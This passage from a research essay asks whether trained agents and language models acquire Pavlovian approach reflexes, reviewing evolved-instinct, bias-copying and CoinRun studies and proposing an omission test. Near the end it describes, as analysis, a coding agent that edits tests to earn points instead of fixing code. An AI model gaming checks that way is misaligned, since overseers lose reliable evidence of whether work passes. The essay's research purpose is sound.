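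A maze with three rewards gave a similar result. Agents trained for short lives kept walking to a small reward in a known place, while agents trained for longer lives searched for larger rewards. The agents trained for short lives also did worse when they had more time.

This is good evidence that training can instill a choice that persists when it is wrong, but weaker evidence that it can instill a Pavlovian response, because no cue in the bandit task predicted reward and the learned choice did not depend on how much reward the agent expected. Because the weights were frozen, the experiments also do not show whether further training would remove the choice.

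*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) used a method closer to evolution. A simulated agent had to reach one of four targets while avoiding hazardous areas. It had a policy network, which learned during the agent's life, and an "instinct" network, which changed only between generations. Each generation had 480 agents, and randomly altered copies of the best 10% formed the next generation.

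The instinct network produced its own movement and a number *s* between 0 and 1 for each direction:

final movement = *s* × policy's movement + (1 − *s*) × instinct's movement

While learning a new target, agents with an evolved instinct entered hazardous areas 0.05 times on average, compared with 75.9 times for agents that started from scratch. An evolved instinct combined with an untrained policy still reduced the average to 33.4, so evolution had built part of the avoidance into the instinct itself.

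The two networks have the same maximum speed, so if the instinct moves the agent away from a place at full speed and *s* is below 0.5, the agent moves away even if its policy pushes towards the place at full speed. Moving a target into a former hazard and removing the penalty would be a kind of omission test, but Grbic and Risi kept the hazards the same throughout. They also designed the separate instinct network themselves, and evolution determined what that network did, so the agents are only partly an example of a response that comes from training alone. A later version, *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021), also uses a fixed instinct network that overrides dangerous actions.

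A network might develop an extra controller that its designer did not build in. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes networks that learned by purely model-free methods over many tasks, yet chose in a two-stage task as if they were model-based. The training method therefore does not determine what kind of control a network ends up using, though this example concerns planning rather than a reflex.

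### Human biases copied from text

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large amount of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. If people tend to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a loss, a model that predicts what people do might reproduce this tendency. Developers then train the model to follow instructions or reason correctly, which is called post-training. An approach bias that came from human text should therefore be stronger in the base model, before post-training, than afterwards.

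*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this. Binz and colleagues collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well language models predicted those responses. Base models predicted them better than their post-trained versions did in nearly every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. In one family of models, the difference for instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations. They suggest that reasoning training may overwrite human biases that the base models had captured, but they did not isolate approach or avoidance.

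Human biases do not always carry over to language models, so a bias in people is weak evidence for the same bias in a model. For example, people tend to agree with a question regardless of what they believe. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

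A copied bias is also hard to interpret. A base model that completes the transcript of a go/no-go experiment is predicting what a human participant would do. If participants press too often when they could win money, an accurate prediction contains the same errors. A Pavlovian weight fitted to that transcript would describe the people being predicted, and the model itself might have no process that responds to reward.

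*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B fictitious results in which people were either averse to losses or drawn to gains. The same design could help test whether training has fixed a model's approach response. If the model presses more after reading that people press too much for reward, and less after reading the opposite, it is probably following the description. A response fixed by training should keep its direction.

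The table compares what should happen under the three explanations.

| Source of the response | Where it should be strongest | Effect of further training on an omission schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Agents with one network for actor and critic | Fades, unless other tasks keep rewarding approach |
| Earlier training | Agents trained for short lives on similar tasks | Fades if all the weights can change, but not if the response is in a fixed network |
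| Human text | Language models before post-training | Fades as the model learns from reward instead of imitation |

### An omission test for a trained agent

To test for a Pavlovian response, an experimenter could first show the agent a new cue, such as a shape, and follow it with a reward whatever the agent does. The cue has to be new because the agent may approach a familiar one out of habit. A second new shape, which predicts nothing, would show how much the agent approaches anything new.

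In this stage the critic should learn while the actor's updates are switched off. Otherwise, a reward that happens to follow an approach could reinforce approaching. If the agent then approaches the rewarded shape more than the other one, the likely cause is the shape's learned value. An agent with separate networks cannot change its behaviour in this stage, so it provides a check on the experiment.

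The experimenter then introduces the omission rule, under which touching the shape cancels the reward. The actor and the critic must both keep learning, because an agent with frozen weights that goes on touching the shape may just be repeating an old policy. If a language model can learn the rule from the conversation, the experimenter could keep its weights frozen but would have to check that it has learned the rule, for example by asking it what touching the shape will do.

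A yoked copy of the agent, like the yoked key in Schwartz and Williams's pigeon experiment, gets a reward on exactly the trials where the first agent earned one, whatever the copy does. If the first agent touches the shape less often than its copy, it has learned something about the omission rule. If both touch it equally often, the first agent may not have learned the rule, and the test provides little evidence about reflexes.

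Even an agent with no Pavlovian response makes some mistakes. To estimate how many, the experimenter can use a neutral task with the same rewards and number of trials, in which the agent chooses between two arbitrary responses and neither involves approaching anything. If the correct response earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the choice steepness μ is the logit of the agent's accuracy, where

logit *p* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

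Accuracy of 99.3%, for example, gives μ = 5. If *p* is the agent's steady rate of correctly withholding on the omission schedule, the formula used earlier to estimate the pigeons' weights becomes:

ω = (μ − logit *p*) ÷ (μ(1 + *p*))

At μ = 5 and *p* = 0.9, the logit is 2.2 and ω is 2.8 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.30. An agent that withholds correctly on 90% of trials therefore still has a substantial Pavlovian weight if it gets 99.3% right in the neutral task. If it gets 90% right in both tasks, μ is 2.2 and ω is zero.

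The estimate depends heavily on μ. With *p* at 0.9, ω is 0.14 if μ is 3 and 0.41 if μ is 10. In actor-critic agents, μ changes because their preferences keep growing during training. So the neutral task has to last as long as the omission task, and the experimenter should repeat the estimate as training goes on. If ω shrinks steadily towards zero, the agent probably had a temporary bias that it was unlearning.

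Finally, the response should grow with the predicted value. Because a larger reward for withholding also strengthens the learned reason to withhold, a better method is to add a free reward *c* to every trial, whatever the agent does. This raises *v* by *c* but leaves the difference between the two action values at 1, so that

*p* = σ(μ[(1 − ω) − ω(*p* + *c*)])

| Free reward on every trial | Correct withholding at ω = 0 | Correct withholding at ω = 0.295 |
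|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 90% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 47% |

A purely instrumental agent has no reason to change its behaviour, while an agent with a Pavlovian weight of 0.295 touches the shape on more than half of the trials when the free reward is 2 and μ = 5. Larger rewards can also make learning less stable, so the neutral task should include the same free rewards.

### What existing experiments show

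No published study seems to have run an omission test like this on a trained agent without a built-in reflex, whether a language model or a deep reinforcement learning agent. No study seems to have run go/no-go or cue-transfer experiments that combine learning with these controls on such agents, either. Relevant results might exist under other names, since machine learning researchers seldom use the vocabulary of animal conditioning.

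Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of language models in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*. They gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a text version of a gambling task that 747 people had done earlier. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 trials, choosing on each trial between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

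Wang and colleagues fitted a choice model with what they call a Pavlovian approach parameter, β, for trials that offered only gains:

probability of gambling = (1 − β) × σ(learned preference) + β, if β is positive

probability of gambling = (1 + β) × σ(learned preference), if β is negative

Here the "learned preference" depends on the sizes of the possible outcomes and on how the model weighs risk. If this preference alone would lead to gambling on half the trials, a β of 0.2 raises the rate to 60% and a β of −0.2 lowers it to 40%. A second parameter works the same way on trials that offered only losses.

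GPT-4 and GPT-4o had negative approach parameters. GPT-4.1 had a positive one that did not differ detectably from the human value. The tendency to avoid gambles on loss trials weakened to about the human level in GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that newer models have become more human-like in approach and avoidance.

These parameters do not measure a Pavlovian response in the sense of the 2006 model. They do not depend on the value of the outcomes, so they cannot show a pull that grows with predicted reward. The models did not learn about a cue, and no response cancelled a reward. Both options required an answer, so choosing the gamble took no more action than choosing the certain points.

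The approach parameter also rests on few observations. It matters most when a model would otherwise decline a gamble. The gamble was worth less on average than the certain points in only 6 of the 30 gain trials, and the same in 3. A model that maximised its average points would gamble on most of the others anyway.

It is also unclear what caused the change. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models more human-like, but they tested only post-trained models. Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models and found that post-training made them less human-like across a wide range of tasks. GPT-4.1 is no longer current, so its results may not apply to newer models.

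An older experiment on deep reinforcement learning agents looks more like an omission test at first sight. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent but pursues an unintended goal.

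The experiment does not pass the test. The agents kept running right when this no longer earned the reward, but the researchers did not let them continue learning after moving the coin. The result therefore shows that a policy can be out of date, as one would expect from an ordinary instrumental learner that had always found reward on the right. The experiment included no yoked copy or new cue, and nobody tested whether the tendency to run right grew with the predicted reward. The agents also ignored the coin, the one object that came with every reward, whereas a sign-tracking animal would have approached it.

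Agents that game a score are not evidence of a Pavlovian response either. Suppose a programming agent earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and it learns to edit the tests instead of fixing the code. Its designers did not want this, but the agent edits the tests because doing so earns points. This is even clearer if the agent plans the edit in advance, because it has then worked out what the edit will achieve.

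In this example, the designers rewarded something other than what they wanted, whereas a pigeon on an omission schedule loses the reward by responding. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by making any edit to the tests cancel the points and letting the agent keep learning. An agent that was gaming the score should stop once it has learned the new rule. If it kept editing the tests, and did so more often when the points available on each trial were higher for reasons unrelated to its actions, a Pavlovian explanation would become plausible.
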